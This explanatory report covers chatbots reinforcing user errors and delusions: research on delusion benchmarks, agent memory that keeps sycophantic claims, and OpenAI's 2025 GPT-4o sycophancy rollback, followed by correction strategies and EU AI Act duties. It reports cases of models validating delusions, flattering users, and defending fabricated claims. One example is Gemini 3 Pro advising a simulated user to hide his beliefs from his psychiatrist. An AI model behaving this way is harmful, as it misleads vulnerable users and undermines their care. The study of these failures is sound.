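Gemini 3 Pro shows that a model can recognise an error without acting on it. While going along with Lee's delusions, it advised him to hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. When the researchers revealed that they were testing it, it accurately described how it had reinforced his delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) similarly found that some smaller open models could identify a user's distress when asked, but failed to act on it when the user expressed it through a delusion.

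Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply to most messages, and Lee was not a real user. Their study can show that a model can disown a long run of its own errors, which GPT-4o could not do, but not whether a user would believe the correction. Nicholls told 404 Media, in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, that people who feel close to a model may give more weight to its false claims. Sen and Lee's results with Drew hint that closeness might also help a correction, but a belief about spinach is very different from a belief that the universe is simulated.

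Tests on real conversations are less encouraging. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. Brooks and the Human Line had helped the researchers find some of these people. GPT-4o gave delusional replies, such as endorsing a user's delusion, 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, gave such replies only 32.3% of the time.

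An extra 100 messages of history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer with more history. But Moore and colleagues' excerpts already contained up to 20 messages before they added any, while Nicholls and colleagues started from none. Some history may help a model detect that something is wrong, and much more may weaken that effect. The two studies also used different models and scoring methods, and Moore and colleagues used an AI judge.

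Models can also be slow to recognise a user's delusion. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user sliding into psychosis. The Claude 4.5 models began describing the situation in clinical terms between days 3 and 6, GPT-5.1 on day 7 or 14 depending on the version, and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models never did. GPT-5.1 never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, even after recognising the problem. Very early recognition also carries a risk. Sterna and colleagues thought that Claude Haiku 4.5, which used clinical terms on day 3, was treating ordinary stress as an illness, and a user who feels misjudged may switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

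### Keeping a correction in place

A model that corrects itself may not stick to the correction. University of Arizona researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations, and Kelley reports in *Study* that some models swung between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Four of the seven, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time when given a second chance. But correcting a factual answer is much easier than what the Brooks case required, which was for the chatbot to abandon a theory it had developed with him after missing many earlier chances to do so. All seven models were also more easily misled about obscure topics, and Brooks's theory was obscure because the chatbot had just invented it.

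The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested newer ones on probability problems and added a wrong answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a plausible justification written by a model accompanied the wrong answer, performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of suggesting it. Brooks's transcript consisted largely of such justifications. Gemini 3 Flash held up best, while DeepSeek V3.2 was good at the problems but easily misled.

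Models can also resist a valid correction. A researcher writing in Stuff (2026) describes asking five models about film and book scenes that don't exist, and warns that a model may defend something it made up even when the user challenges it with facts. Users therefore can't learn much about a claim's truth from whether a chatbot backs down or stands by it.

Developers may be able to weaken a delusional spiral before the user's beliefs need correcting. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts and had them talk to chatbots. When the chatbots adjusted their replies to signs of delusion in the user's language, those signs escalated substantially less. Real users may be harder to calm because, unlike simulated ones, they can lose sleep and quarrel with family.

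A chatbot could also automate the check Brooks eventually did himself. When a user asks whether a discovery is real, the system could send a neutral summary of the claim to a fresh copy of the model, without the conversation, and show the user the answer. Someone would have to make sure the summary was neutral, because a model influenced by the conversation might write one as leading as Brooks's first question to Gemini.

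## Assistants with memory: errors that return in later conversations

Many assistants now bring notes from old chats into new ones, so a new chat doesn't always give the model a fresh start. The notes save users from explaining an allergy or a project every week, but they can also carry an error into later chats after the assistant has corrected it.

### How an error gets into memory and back out

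An assistant's memory works as a loop. During or after a chat, a model writes notes on details that might be useful later. It may also condense the notes, for instance by merging two on the same subject. When the user starts another chat, software looks for relevant notes and adds them to the model's context. The model uses them in its answer, and the new chat can produce further notes.

Memory systems work in different ways. Mem0 extracts facts from each new exchange, compares them with similar stored facts, and then adds, updates or deletes entries, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT uses a background process called "dreaming" to pick out useful information from a user's past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

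Suppose the assistant that blamed the tenant's dishwasher seal has a memory of this kind. On Monday it says the seal is worn, the tenant believes it, and the assistant saves the note "dishwasher has worn door seal, replacement ordered". On Wednesday it retracts the claim and blames the drain hose, but the note stays the same. A month later, the tenant opens a new chat and asks for an email to the landlord listing what the kitchen needs. The software finds the note, and the model puts a worn seal on the list. Its context contains neither the original guess nor the retraction, so nothing there indicates that the note is wrong. Reading the claim again may make it seem truer to the tenant.

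*HaluMem* (2025) found that errors can enter when a system extracts notes, updates them or answers from them, and that they build up from one stage to the next. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documented four incidents in which an agent in everyday use made things up. In all four, the model had written fluently from faulty text that the surrounding software supplied, such as old alerts or summaries of earlier days with no indication of their origin.

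### What happens when an agent saves a bad claim

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed test of this loop, the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB), which has 1,600 tasks. The researchers ran sixteen models in two open-source assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write their own notes to files.

In each task, a scripted user makes a claim during a five-message chat. One user insists that throwing things away is never right and that people should catalogue everything using a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The researchers then wipe the conversation and keep only the agent's notes. In a new chat, the user doesn't mention the method and asks for a decluttering guide for clients. One agent had saved a note that the user preferred the method, and its guide told the clients to catalogue every item.

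An AI judge scored the three answers in the second chat on whether they sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it further. The failure rate, which is the average across these four measures, was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

The second figure is high because some questions can lead a model to make the same mistake even without a note. For example, one user who has told his 19-year-old son to find a goal or join the military asks whether to stand his ground. A model with no record of the earlier chat may still side with him.

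The gap of 32.5 points probably overstates the notes' effect. The study did not randomize which claims the agents saved, and a model that agrees easily may both save more claims and endorse more of them later. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same model in the same assistant, the gap was 25.3 points. The judge could also see in the agent's notes which claims had been saved, which may have made it more likely to find their influence. Still, all 32 combinations of model and assistant endorsed saved claims more often than unsaved ones.

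Newer models do much better. Under Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol, and the share of claims saved fell from 58.9% to 20.0%. Across the latest models from four developers, the failure rate was 40.8% with a saved claim and 16.8% without. For their predecessors, the rates were 75.9% and 47.3%. The gap therefore shrank slightly, from 28.6 to 24.0 percentage points, though Mao and colleagues emphasise that saving a claim now multiplies the failure rate by 2.4, up from 1.6. The ratio rose because the failure rate fell proportionally more without a saved claim than with one.

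### Opinions that turn into facts

Agents often give a claim more authority when they write it down. Mao and colleagues call this status promotion and found it in 38.8% of runs. Because agents saved a claim in only about 40% of runs, promotion seems to be normal when they save one, although the researchers measured the two rates differently. In 25.0% of runs, the agent also dropped the attribution from the note, so that "the user thinks X" became "X".

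In one task, a user argued that Chapter 11 bankruptcy is a strategic "reset button" for a business. Hermes-Agent, running a small Qwen model, saved one line labelled as a user note. OpenClaw, running a larger one, wrote a profile of a property and casino owner who had used Chapter 11 strategically in three major deals and had a matching "philosophy". OpenClaw's later answers got the worst possible score on all four measures.

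A claim's wording strongly affected whether agents saved it. Under Hermes-Agent, they saved 74% of claims phrased as notes about the user and 23% of those phrased as passing opinions. The failure rate in the second chat also varied with the agent's reply in the first. It was 21.6% if the agent had challenged the claim and 69.5% if it had agreed to remember or apply it.

Saved claims also affect chats about unrelated subjects. In one task, a user mentions carrying a gene for a serious neurological disease, then asks in a second chat how to discuss career goals in a graduate school interview. The user does carry the gene, but hasn't asked for it to come up in the second chat. In tasks where the second chat was about something unrelated, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one. Users may find it harder to spot an error that returns under another subject, because they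 aren't thinking about the conversation it came from.

### Four ways to repair the notes

Mao and colleagues tested three repairs after the first chat, using one model, MiniMax-M3. The table gives failure rates when the second chat stayed on the same subject.

| Repair | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in chat | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
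| The agent gets an instruction to treat every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

These differences look small partly because MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so most runs had no bad note to repair. A user whose agent had saved the claim might benefit more. Retracting the claim in chat probably helped so little because the agent could not see the first chat during the second. The retraction could work only if it led the agent to change its notes, which nobody had asked it to do.

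Asking the agent to edit its notes worked better but didn't reliably remove the claim. After two rounds of requests, the notes still contained 75.2% of the saved claims under Hermes-Agent and 76.5% under OpenClaw. Even so, the overall failure rate under Hermes-Agent fell to 29.9%, about the same as in runs that had never saved the claim (30.0%). Perhaps the agent had reworded many notes without deleting them. The researchers detected saved claims partly by matching words, so a note saying "the user no longer believes X" could count as a surviving claim. A user who asks an assistant to forget something can read the notes afterwards to check whether the claim is gone.

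Treating every note as unverified gave the lowest failure rates, but it means the agent also treats correct notes as unverified. PASB didn't measure this drawback. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) did, using simulated agents that decided whether to give an employee access to files. Agents told not to trust their memory referred every request to someone else, even when the stored information was right. A milder label, "unverified", worked on some models and had no effect on others. The agents made good decisions when they could check their memory against an official staff directory, but Kwon had ensured that the directory was accurate.

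Mao and colleagues' fourth method was to intervene before the agent wrote anything. A strong instruction against saving the claim cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2% under Hermes-Agent, and the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%. A weak warning lowered the failure rate only to 33.6%.

Saving fewer claims explains only part of the strong instruction's effect. The published figures imply that MiniMax-M3 failed in about 53% of runs with a saved claim and 30% of those without. Preventing about 9 saves per 100 runs should therefore have lowered the failure rate by about 2 percentage points, but it fell by 6. The instruction may also have made the agent more sceptical of the claim. The notes it still wrote were less likely to promote the claim, which could have helped too. The researchers did not test how many useful notes such an instruction would prevent.

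### When the assistant made the claim

Unlike the dishwasher error, the claims in PASB came from users rather than the assistant. Many were opinions, not factual errors. For half of the tasks, the "right" answer was the top comment on an online advice forum, for example about whether a man could ask his fiancée not to wear jewellery from her first wedding. The benchmark scored the agents' answers, so it can't show whether a person who had accepted a correction would believe the claim again when an assistant repeated it.

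Chen and colleagues studied something closer to an assistant's own error. In their main example, an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without asking, and the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should ask before declining it. The researchers paired each history like this with one in which the user had accepted the offer. They counted a pair as correct only if the assistant asked when the user hadn't accepted and acted without asking when the user had. Four fairly small models, each tested with four memory systems, got between 0% and 23% of the pairs right.

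Giving the models the complete history didn't solve the problem; they scored between 3% and 14%. Adding only the text of the assistant's proposals often made things worse. With Qwen3.8-Flash and Mem0, the agent carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped most of the models and raised Qwen's score from 9% to 34%.

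A memory could label factual claims in a similar way. The note would read "the assistant guessed that the door seal might be worn; nobody has checked" instead of "dishwasher has worn door seal". Kwon's experiments suggest that expressing doubt would matter more than naming the source. When a note that Alice was an administrator began with "a user states", most models improperly granted access just as often as without those words. With "probably" in the note, improper approvals fell from 81% of requests to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. The word "reportedly" made little difference to most models.

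### What condensing loses

Memory systems tend to remove words that mark a claim as tentative. Kwon gave the memory products Mem0 and LangMem tentative remarks such as "a user mentioned Alice was promoted", and both rewrote every one as a plain fact about Alice's access rights. A system that stored the original wording never did this. Kwon used the same model to condense the notes in both products, so a different model might keep more of the doubt.

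Condensed notes also go out of date. In another of Kwon's tests, a conversation mentioned Alice's promotion in passing. If someone later said in the same conversation that she had lost the role, both products updated their notes, and the agent approved no improper requests. If she lost it without anyone telling the assistant, the agent approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Kwon used only four conversations for each condition, but the cause is simple. If a plumber finds the loose hose and the tenant never tells the assistant, the note about the seal doesn't change.

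People who use AI companions described similar problems in interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026). One person's companion still treated a cold from weeks earlier as current. In another person's role-play, the AI played a struggling student whose grades had improved after two years in the story, but it went back to playing the student as struggling.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that if an assistant's note keeps a wrong conclusion but drops the evidence behind it, the model can repeat the old answer even after a later correction. When notes kept the evidence, the model could work out the right answer. In the dishwasher example, such a note would include "water on the kitchen floor after each wash" along with the guess about the seal.

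An agent can also keep an error in its memory after observing evidence against it. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) traced an agent that rewrote its memory after every step of a text-based simulation. Its notes recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. Its next notes corrected the location but not the pot, and the wrong location later returned. The researchers picked this example after the fact, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

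Checking notes before saving them helps somewhat. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, had a model rate how well the available context supported each proposed note, and rejected notes with low scores. They planted errors in two sets of conversations so that half of the proposed facts were false. Of the facts that passed the check, 34.1% were false in the first set and 36.7% in the second. In the first set, the check also rejected 42% of the true facts. This kind of check is better suited to catching a garbled note than a false claim. If the assistant wrongly told the tenant that the seal was worn, the conversation would still support a note saying so.

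### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The notes came from 65 of the 80 people who donated their chat histories. A search for words such as "remember" and "save" found no user request for 96% of the notes, so most people had apparently asked for few of them.

An AI judge compared each note with what the user had written. It rated 77% as restating the user's words and 14% as reasonable inferences. Another 5% had weak support and 4% had none, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. For example, "Give me bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana."

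Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure seems to be the average share of a note's words that also appeared in the user's messages. This is a loose test, because a note can contradict the user and still share most of their words, as "the seal isn't worn" does with "the seal is worn."

A note can also match the conversation and still be false. One note recorded that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and had learned that it is a project management tool. That description is correct, but if ChatGPT had explained the chart wrongly, it could have saved its own mistake as something the user had learned. The audit didn't check whether the notes were true, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

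### Repeating an error without endorsing it

Errors can circulate through published text as well as private notes. In *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), four models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate reports. From the third round, some writers received AI articles from the previous round among their sources, while others received more of the original reports.

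In the last round, writers repeated the complete false claim more often when they had reused AI articles (92 of 96 articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they hadn't), but they endorsed it less often (14 articles, compared with 22). For example, several articles about a NASA briefing held in Washington reported that many people placed it in Houston, which gave the next writer the wrong city and a vague remark about who believed it.

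Liu also tried removing the false detail from the reused articles, for example by changing "in Houston" to "in one location". This made little difference, because the original reports still named the city. False claims that the writer didn't reject appeared in 35 of 48 articles without the edits and 36 of 48 with them, and a second run found 36 in both groups. About half of the reused articles had no passage that Liu could edit, which made any benefit harder to detect. The writers also received three inaccurate reports for every accurate one, so errors may persist less often when more of the sources are accurate.

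An assistant's notes could preserve an error in the same way. "The assistant first suspected the door seal" is true and doesn't endorse the suspicion, but it could still lead a later model to bring up the seal. Deleting the note would avoid this, but if an old chat still contains the claim, it may be safer to keep a note that rejects it, such as "The door seal is fine. The leak came from the drain hose." Mao and colleagues let the agent either correct or delete its notes, so their results don't show which works better.

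### What users can inspect and delete

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can ask what it remembers, read a summary of its memory and type corrections into it. Some can also edit individual saved memories or see earlier versions. But the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. An answer sometimes comes with a list of sources, such as the chats or saved memories that contributed to it, and that list can also be incomplete. A user who finds no trace of an error therefore can't be sure it is gone.

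According to OpenAI, saved memories remain until the user deletes them, while details that ChatGPT draws from past chats can change over time. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. If the tenant has emailed the landlord about a worn seal, ChatGPT could pick up the claim again from that email, even after the tenant has deleted the note and the chat.

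A user can get a second opinion that doesn't depend on old notes by opening a temporary chat and choosing the "Unpersonalized" setting before it starts. The tenant needs an ordinary new chat to test whether a correction has worked, and could copy Mao and colleagues' method by asking what the kitchen needs without mentioning the dishwasher. If the answer includes a new door seal, the list of sources may show where the claim is still stored.

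## The GPT-4o rollback: what withdrawing a model leaves in place

Editing a saved note fixes the assistant for one user. When the fault is in the model itself, the company can replace the model for everyone, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The replacement changed ChatGPT's later replies but not the ones people had already read.

### Five days in April

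OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see problems with the model's behavior. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a user's messages, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

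OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that it reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that people might make "meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

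OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was much more detailed, and Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, likened it to the report engineers write after an outage. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more of those that score well. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

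Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it.

OpenAI also found that a user's saved memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. It did not explain how memory did this. Perhaps a saved note describing the user's idea as brilliant gave the model more to praise. If so, the note would have remained after the rollback.

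### What the rollback restored

OpenAI replaced the April update with a version it had released in late March. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that staff called the April update HH and the March version GG. GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

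This helps explain how Allan Brooks could start his three-week conversation on 6 May, about a week after the rollback finished. The rollback removed the worst version, but people whom GG had misled in early April went back to using it. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, did not arrive until August.

Even a return to a perfectly honest model would have left much of the withdrawn model's influence in place. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Suppose another user asked in earnest on Saturday 26 April, and ChatGPT called the plan brilliant. On Wednesday this user has the restored model but still thinks the plan is brilliant. If they quit their job on Monday, they are still unemployed. Saturday's chat remains in their history, and if they reopen it, the praise is part of the restored model's context. If ChatGPT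 saved a note about the "brilliant café concept", the note can carry the praise into new chats until the user deletes it.

Old chats can remain after the model that wrote them is withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 a month later. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, existing GPT-5.1 conversations would automatically continue on newer models. This may help if the newer model recognizes when a conversation has gone wrong. In tests by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 treated a long delusional conversation as a reason to intervene, while Gemini 3 Pro mostly went along with the delusion. But even a model that would intervene can do so in an old chat only if the user returns to it.

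Neither of OpenAI's posts describes contacting the people who had used the update, or checking the notes the model had saved about them. In the second post, OpenAI admits to "communication errors", but these were failing to announce the update and publishing release notes with too little detail. The remedies OpenAI promises there, such as sycophancy tests and an optional trial phase, are for future models.

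The posts were public and the press covered the rollback widely, so many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users probably heard that it had been too flattering. But for the would-be café owner, this news is no more specific than the typical debriefing in Greenspan and Loftus's study. They would have to remember Saturday's chat, connect it with the news and work out how much of the praise to discount.

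### When the deadline has passed

Wrong information about voting is easier to correct than flattery, but a correction can come too late. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes tests of seven AI services before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, using questions taken from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained a fact that was wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going to vote on the wrong day or skipping a required step. States United's *AI and Elections* also warns that a wrong answer could send someone to the wrong polling place.

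Researchers asked these questions, so the results don't show how many voters received wrong answers or believed them. But suppose a chatbot wrongly told a voter that the polls were open until 4 November. A correction on the 4th might remove the false belief completely, making the residual share zero, but the voter would already have missed the chance to vote.

The two cases need different responses. When a model gives many people the same wrong voting date, one true date can replace it. A company could find the error and write the correction within hours, which may be all the time it has. The flattering model gave each user a different claim, so corrections take much longer to prepare. Users also had different deadlines. The café owner might have had weeks before signing a lease, while someone who had stopped taking medication might have needed to hear within a day.

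### Repairing the damage in order

No published study appears to have tested a complete response to an error that an AI system has spread to many people. But evidence supports several parts of such a response and suggests an order for carrying them out.

The company should first stop the error, because repetition makes a claim seem truer and each day adds more people to correct. In April, OpenAI sensibly changed the model's instructions before restoring the old model, because it could change them faster. User complaints had drawn attention to the problem. Automated tools can also reveal problems, but only those they were designed to detect. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because such tools had detected an increase in flagged content.

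Staff then need to identify the false claims and the people who saw them. For a wrong registration date, searching for chats about that state might be enough. Flattery can't be found by keyword, so staff would have to use a model to classify the conversations. OpenAI's safety team did something similar after August 2025, when it analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put this at the equivalent of 560,000 people.

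Estimating the percentage of users with such signs is easier than deciding whom to contact. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 would have the signs, and the classifier would flag 630 of them and about 10,000 others. A search for false statements would also miss advice that was true but misleading, like some of the arguments in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments. Researchers have yet to test how reliably a model can find another model's errors in old chats.

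The most urgent corrections shouldn't wait for this search to finish. The company can rank the errors by how much harm they could do and how soon. In Gardner's sample, the answers that could make someone lose their vote would come before the other inaccurate ones, starting with those about the nearest deadlines. If a deadline is tomorrow, a two-line correction should go out today, without waiting for a full explanation next week. This ranking is based on common sense rather than an experiment.

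For less urgent errors, the company should repair saved notes and old chats before it notifies users. Otherwise the assistant could repeat the error after a user has read the correction. Mao and colleagues found that about three-quarters of saved claims survived when users asked an agent to fix its notes, so the company should edit the stored text directly and check the result.

The best evidence on how to fix old chats comes from the meeting-scheduling experiment, in which removing the repeated false claims nearly eliminated false answers. But deleting replies from a user's chat would destroy their record of what the chatbot told them. A company could instead leave the whole chat visible to the user and hide the faulty replies from the model. Someone would need to test whether this confuses people who continue the conversation.

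The correction should name the false claim and give the true account. Kan and colleagues' minibus experiment and Greenspan and Loftus's study both support this. It makes sense to post the correction in the chat where the error appeared, so the user can see what it refers to, and to email people who have stopped using the app. US regulators similarly made Listerine's manufacturer correct its claims in its own advertisements. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis suggests that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, but it is unclear whether sending them by chat or email makes a difference.

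A correction for flattery needs to explain the praise. A message to the café owner might read, "On 26 April, ChatGPT called your café plan brilliant. A fault that week made it praise plans too readily. It hadn't checked your costs or your competitors, so its praise isn't evidence that the plan is good." The message leaves open whether the plan is bad, because OpenAI wouldn't know. This resembles McFarland and colleagues' debriefing, which dismissed both the test and the score.

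One message may not be enough, since about half of the improvement in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiment disappeared within a month. Reminders should help, but too many would annoy people, and the right number is unknown.

Finally, the company should measure which false beliefs remain. It could question a random sample of users a few weeks later about the claim and about decisions that depend on it. If the error isn't urgent, it could send the correction in two waves and question both groups before the second wave goes out. The second group would then serve as a comparison and still receive the correction. Thumbs-up ratings would be a poor substitute, because users had liked the flattering update. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI introduced after the rollback can help prevent a repeat, but they don't measure what users believe.

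### Reach and wording

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a faulty update leads a chatbot to make a false claim to 1,000,000 people, and 300,000 of them believe it. The company's correction reaches 40% of those believers and leaves a residual share of 25% among the people it reaches. For simplicity, assume this means that a quarter of the people reached still fully hold the belief and the rest have given it up.

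The correction reaches 120,000 of the convinced people, and 30,000 of those remain misled. It never reaches the other 180,000. In total, 210,000 people still believe the falsehood. If *C* is the number convinced, *r* the fraction reached and *s* the residual share, the number still misled is

$$M = C\,[1 - r(1 - s)]$$

The table shows what happens when the company improves one part of its response.

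| Correction | Reached | Residual share among those reached | Still misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40% | 25% | 210,000 |
| Perfect wording | 40% | 0% | 180,000 |
| Twice the reach | 80% | 25% | 120,000 |
| A vague notice that reaches everyone | 100% | 86% | 258,000 |

Perfect wording would help another 30,000 people, and doubling the reach would help another 90,000. Even raising the reach from 40% to 54% would help more people than perfecting the wording. An extra percentage point of reach, *r*, helps more than a percentage point off the residual share, *s*, whenever *r* is smaller than 1 − *s*, and here *r* is 40% and 1 − *s* is 75%. A company that already reached 90% of people would gain more by improving the message.

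The last row shows the danger of making a correction vague so that it reaches more people. Its 86% is the residual share for the false camera detail after the typical debriefing in Greenspan and Loftus's study (65/76). After the longer debriefing, which named the detail, the share was 24% (18/76), so 25% is plausible for a specific correction that people read.

The estimate that 210,000 people still hold the belief may be too low a month later. If half of the 90,000 people who gave it up returned to it, the total would rise to 255,000. But some of the people the company failed to reach would forget the claim or learn the truth elsewhere.

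"Reached" here means having read and understood the correction, so the number of emails sent would overstate how many people were reached. The people hardest to reach may also be the ones who most need the correction. For example, someone who followed the chatbot's bad advice and then stopped using the chatbot would never see a message in the app.

### Reasons to hesitate

A notice might spread the error it is meant to correct. The company can't see who believed the claim, so it has to write to everyone who was exposed. If it reaches 40% of them, that is 400,000 people, 280,000 of whom never believed the claim. If the notice accidentally persuaded 1% of those, it would create 2,800 new believers while correcting 90,000 people. A public announcement is riskier because it would also show the claim to people who had never seen it.

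The privacy objection is harder to dismiss, because to write to users individually, the company has to search conversations they may consider private. OpenAI already searches conversations for some purposes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it wasn't looking for signs of psychological distress in early 2025, but by November it was searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Software could look for one false claim and notify users without an employee reading their chats.

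The notice can also reveal private information about a user. Someone else might see an email about stopping medication on a shared computer or a locked phone. The company could write only that it has corrected an answer and ask the user to log in, but fewer people would then see the correction. For an error about medication, it may be worth accepting that and sending a second message a day later. These are guesses, since they depend on how users would react.

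The notices would alarm some people. A user who thinks that security agencies are watching them, as Brooks did, might take an unexpected message about their chats as proof. A trained person would probably be safer for such a user than an automated message. Other users might learn to ignore the notices if they came often, which is a reason to reserve them for errors that could cause real harm. Admitting an error can also affect trust, although the chatbot in Sen and Lee's experiment received higher trust ratings when it corrected itself than when someone else corrected it.

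The company's lawyers might object that if it wrote to users to say "we told you something false," the letter could become evidence in court. OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits by late November 2025. Staying silent is also legally risky, because the company's records might show that it knew about an error and didn't warn anyone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance covers reports to regulators, and a company might want a similar one before it writes to users.

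### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains duties to correct faults and inform others about them, but the duties that now apply are owed mainly to regulators. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Since August 2025, their providers have had to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities.

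The AI Office could not enforce this until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now require a provider to take corrective measures, and in serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to begin with technical discussions. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. None of this applied when OpenAI released and withdrew its April 2025 update.

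Withdrawing or recalling a model would stop the error, as the rollback did, but no one would learn from it which answers had been wrong. Many false beliefs would also fall outside the duty to report serious incidents, which are those that lead to a grave outcome such as a death. A wrong answer about a dishwasher, for example, would probably not qualify.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers must also make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule requires only a general notice in advance, and providers don't have to correct anything later under it.

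Stricter duties cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in hiring and education. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. For widespread infringements and certain other serious incidents, the limit is two days. Providers must also investigate, and they must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

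The listed start date for this reporting duty is 2 August 2026. But an amending law postponed the main high-risk rules, including those that define which systems are high-risk, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duty may therefore apply to few systems for now.

*Article 20*, the nearest thing to a duty to tell people about a fault, has also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. As published on the European Commission's website, it requires a provider whose system breaks the Act's rules to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, "deployers", and notify the authorities if the system poses a risk.

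Under the Act, a deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If a housing agency ran a high-risk system to assess tenants, it would be the deployer and the provider would have to inform it, but Article 20 does not require anyone to tell the tenants.
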